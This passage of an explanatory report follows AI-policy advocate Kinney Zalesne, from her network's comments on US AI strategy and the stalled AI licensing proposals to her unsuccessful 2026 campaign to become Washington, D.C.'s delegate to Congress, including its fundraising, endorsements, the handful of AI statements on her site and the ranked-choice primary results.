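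Later in 2025 the GETTING-Plurality Research Network sent the new administration comments on its planned AI strategy. The network still wanted a global body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force and public computing power, which it now tied to national security and competition with China. It also asked the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute, a government office that worked with companies on standards. It did not ask for licensing. It favored requiring risk assessments in some high-risk cases, but on broader regulation it asked officials only to "consider whether" a framework was necessary.

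The softer approach may have been tactical, since the administration had just revoked rules much weaker than licensing. The comments list Hubbard, Wagman and Stanger among the contributors but not Zalesne, so they are not evidence that she had changed her mind.

As of late 2026, there is no evidence that the United States has adopted the Roadmap's licensing system or coordinating regulator, or that governments have agreed to its global accord. American policy debate has partly moved to whether federal law should override state AI laws. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites sources on this dispute.

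There has been somewhat more progress on public computing power. In 2024 the government began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to computers and data. The advocacy group Encode was still asking for the resource to be permanently funded in 2025, according to Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan*. Even with that funding, it would mainly serve researchers, while Allen and colleagues also wanted computing power for the government's own tests of AI models.

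## How did AI figure in Zalesne's 2026 run for Congress?

The Roadmap's licensing system would have needed an act of Congress, and in July 2025 Zalesne began campaigning to become Washington, D.C.'s delegate to Congress. She ran mainly on protecting the city from the Trump administration and congressional Republicans. Her campaign site had four sentences on AI, and she seems to have said little about it elsewhere. She finished third in the June 2026 Democratic primary, with about 8 percent of the vote.

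### Fundraising for the Democrats

According to The Augur Bit, Zalesne had returned to party politics in 2022 as a deputy national finance chair of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). *Meet the candidates running to be D.C.’s delegate to Congress*, a guide to the race from the local news site The 51st, describes her as a prominent fundraiser. Neither she nor the DNC seems to have published how much she raised.

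It is also unclear when she left the post. Her launch announcement, Kinney for DC's *Kinney Zalesne Announces Run for DC Delegate* (2025), listed it as a current job, as did Washingtonian (2025). But The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, reported in *Former DNC official launches primary challenge for DC delegate seat* that she had "previously served" in it. Her own announcement is the better evidence, so she probably still held the post when she entered the race.

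In 2024 Zalesne was also a national co-chair of Women for Harris, a political committee within Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Her biographies don't describe her duties in that role. That year she wrote an op-ed for the *Times of Israel* arguing that Harris would look out for Israel's interests.

### A seat without a floor vote

D.C.'s delegate can introduce bills, offer amendments, speak on the House floor and vote in committee, but cannot cast a final vote on a bill, according to Ballotpedia's *Robert White wins Democratic primary* (2026). A delegate could write an AI licensing bill and vote for it in committee, but could not vote on its passage by the full House. Much of the job is defending the city against Congress, which can overturn D.C.'s laws and control its budget.

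Eleanor Holmes Norton had held the seat since 1991. Zalesne registered as a candidate on July 14, 2025, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2025), and announced her run the following week. Norton, then 88, was telling reporters she would run again, while her staff walked back her comments. Norton's campaign filed its termination report on January 25, 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Eleanor Holmes Norton ends House reelection campaign* (2026), and she announced her retirement the next day.

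Zalesne therefore spent her first six months challenging an incumbent much of the city revered. She thought she needed the early start because few voters had heard of her. Four other Democrats made the primary ballot: council members Robert White and Brooke Pinto, former Norton aide Trent Holbrook, and Greg Jaczko, who had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Money and endorsements

Zalesne's campaign said it raised more than $250,000 in its first 24 hours. It reported raising more than $435,000 in its first ten weeks in Kinney for DC's *KINNEYFORDC raised $435K in the first quarter* (2025). By May 27, 2026, the total was nearly $796,000, according to NOTUS's analysis of federal filings in *The D.C. Delegate Race Is Already the Most Expensive on Record* (2026). More than half of that came in the first ten weeks of a ten-month campaign. Zalesne had also lent the campaign $85,000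 by the end of March, according to NOTUS's *D.C. Delegate Fundraising Heats Up as the Race Gets Angry and Personal* (2026).

Her best-known supporters were national figures, including former attorney general Eric Holder, former DNC chair Jaime Harrison, former Navy secretary Carlos Del Toro and three House Democrats: Josh Gottheimer, Teresa Leger Fernández and Suhas Subramanyam. Washington Jewish Week's *Primary Choices in Maryland, DC* also endorsed her, largely for her support of Israel and the Jewish community. White had national backers too, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren and the Congressional Black Caucus, but he also had the support of local unions and two council colleagues. The supporters quoted in Kinney for DC's *Endorsements* mostly praised Zalesne's national relationships, her character and her work at College Summit, and none mentioned technology.

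### Home rule, statehood and affordability

Zalesne told WTOP that her top three priorities were home rule, statehood and affordability. Home rule is D.C.'s limited right to govern itself through an elected mayor and council. She proposed defending it with a "Capital Caucus" of House members from D.C., Maryland, Virginia and nearby areas, who would oppose federal interference together. D.C. has one delegate and no senators, so it has few votes to trade on its own.

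Zalesne planned to win statehood by building support among Democrats and seeking a "grand bargain" with some Republicans. She would measure progress in her first term by the number of Democrats publicly committed to statehood and the number of Republicans more willing to make a deal. She did not specify what Republicans would get, which is the hard part because D.C. would almost certainly elect two Democratic senators. White and Pinto both openly cited those Senate seats as a reason for Democrats to support statehood in WTOP's *DC delegate candidates outline priorities on statehood economy and safety* (2026).

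Zalesne was more specific about affordability. She wanted larger tax credits for low-income housing, support for community land trusts, and taller buildings outside the city's historic center. "We're a company town, and the company hates us," she told WTOP, and she also wanted the local economy to depend less on federal jobs.

### Four sentences on AI

"Technology and AI" is the last of six topics in Kinney for DC's *Kinney on the Issues*. Zalesne predicted that AI would soon change every kind of work, including trucking and medicine. She believed officials had to support innovation and competition while demanding that technology work for people. She called this "the test of 21st century leadership" and cited her jobs at Microsoft and Harvard as evidence that she could do both.

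On her campaign site, Zalesne restated in plainer words the Roadmap's first principle, that technology ought to advance human flourishing. She also kept its concern with competition, though she no longer mentioned anti-monopoly enforcement. She predicted that jobs would change but did not say whether workers would gain or lose, and she did not propose any way to influence that outcome, although the Roadmap had.

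Zalesne did not mention the rest of the program: licenses for advanced labs, a coordinating regulator, public computing power and an international accord. She also named no particular danger from AI, such as fraud, biased decisions or loss of human control. Voters could not have learned from the statement how she would vote on an AI bill, since nearly any candidate could have signed it, including one who opposed licensing.

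Some of this vagueness is due to the format, since her entries on housing and education also include few specific measures. But she gave details of her housing policy when WTOP asked, and there is no sign that she did the same for AI. Licensing would have been an awkward promise for a delegate in a Republican-controlled House, so its absence does not show that she had given up on it.

Zalesne called herself "a leader on a team at Harvard", a grander description than Harvard or her own website gives. She gave her Microsoft title as General Manager for Responsible Growth, which sounds closer to AI policy than the corporate strategy title she gave WTOP.

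Zalesne also owned Microsoft stock worth between $5 million and $25 million, according to the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Financial Disclosure Report* (2026). Members of Congress may own shares in companies that their votes affect, and nothing suggests that the holding shaped her views. Still, strict or lenient rules for AI labs could have changed the value of her shares. If she had won and joined a committee that handled AI bills, voters would have had good reason to ask whether she planned to sell.

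### Interviews and forums

WTOP did not ask the candidates about AI, and Zalesne did not raise it in her answers. Her closest comment was a call for more spending on retraining, which she tied to the administration's cuts to the federal workforce. She summed up the delegate's job as "autonomy and economy". The Roadmap had also linked the two, so she may have brought the idea from Harvard. But "autonomy" is a common word in D.C. politics, and Pinto used it too.

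*A Talk With Top 3 Delegate Candidates* (Devaney, Rienzo and Starrels, 2026) reports local journalists' interviews with the three leading candidates. Zalesne said that she could help make D.C. a technology hub and that nobody else in the race had serious business experience. Pinto, rather than Zalesne, talked about AI, saying the city could become an East Coast center for the industry. Help Me Vote's unsigned voter guide, *Kinney Zalesne*, paraphrases some of Zalesne's answers at two forums in May, on subjects such as Metro funding and federal land. None of the paraphrased answers concerns AI, but the guide doesn't cover all her answers.

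Zalesne's two main rivals, Pinto and White, had at least a small legislative record on AI. In 2024 they backed a D.C. Council bill to restrict AI-generated political ads, according to The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI*. The bill did not pass. Zalesne had written far more about AI than either of them, and had warned in the Roadmap about its effect on elections, but she does not seem to have campaigned on this difference.

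### The primary result

White won easily. The table sets the candidates' votes beside the money they had reported by May 27.

| Candidate | Raised | Spent | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert White | $683,000 | $587,000 | 86,871 | 63.6% |
| Brooke Pinto | $1.5 million | $1.1 million | 28,550 | 20.9% |
| Kinney Zalesne | $796,000 | $590,000 | 10,666 | 7.8% |

Holbrook and Jaczko each received less than 5 percent. An earlier count in The 51st's *Here are the 2026 Democratic primary results* (2026) had Pinto about a percentage point higher.

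Zalesne and White had spent almost the same amount by late May, or about $55 per vote for her and $7 per vote for him. White had held a citywide council seat for a decade, so he did not have to spend money introducing himself to voters. Zalesne spent $304,000 in the eight weeks to May 27, when her advertising campaign was running. A City Cast DC poll in the middle of that period had her at 4 percent, with 29 percent undecided. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of her ideas on AI, since few of them can have encountered any.

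### Ranked-choice voting

The June primary used ranked-choice voting, which the Roadmap recommends. D.C. voters had approved it in November 2024 through a ballot measure, Initiative 83, and the primary was its first use in the city, as WTOP's *DC primary election results* (2026) reported. There is no evidence that the Roadmap influenced the measure.

Voters could rank up to five candidates for delegate. Under the rules in the D.C. Board of Elections' *Voter Guide Primary 2026* (2026), a candidate with a majority of first choices wins. Otherwise, the board eliminates the last-placed candidate and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority. White won the delegate primary with a majority of first choices. Oye Owolewa won the at-large council primary only after eight rounds.

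Zalesne and her co-authors had hoped that the need for second choices would make campaigns less hostile, but it did not in this race. In April, Pinto's campaign published a 67-page file of opposition research on White that included his home address. Zalesne, who needed second choices more than either, responded by attacking both. She asked whether Pinto had been malevolent or incompetent, accused White of working with Republican donors to bring the Trump Hotel to D.C., and told The 51st that the two were "embarrassing themselves".

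One race is weak evidence against the theory, since the campaigns had no experience with the system and the contest might have been nastier under the old rules. But the incentive was not strong enough to restrain even a candidate who had co-written the argument for it.

The Roadmap also recommended nonpartisan primaries, which D.C. does not have. Initiative 83 would have made a smaller change, letting independents vote in party primaries, but the council declined to fund it. About three-quarters of the city's registered voters are Democrats, so the Democratic primary effectively chose the delegate, and independents could not vote in it. White won the general election in November with 87 percent of the vote.

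### Since the primary

Zalesne conceded and called White to congratulate him. She told WTOP that she had offered her "assistance in any way he needs going forward". She does not appear to have announced a new position or published more on AI since, though advisory work like hers at Harvard often isn't announced.
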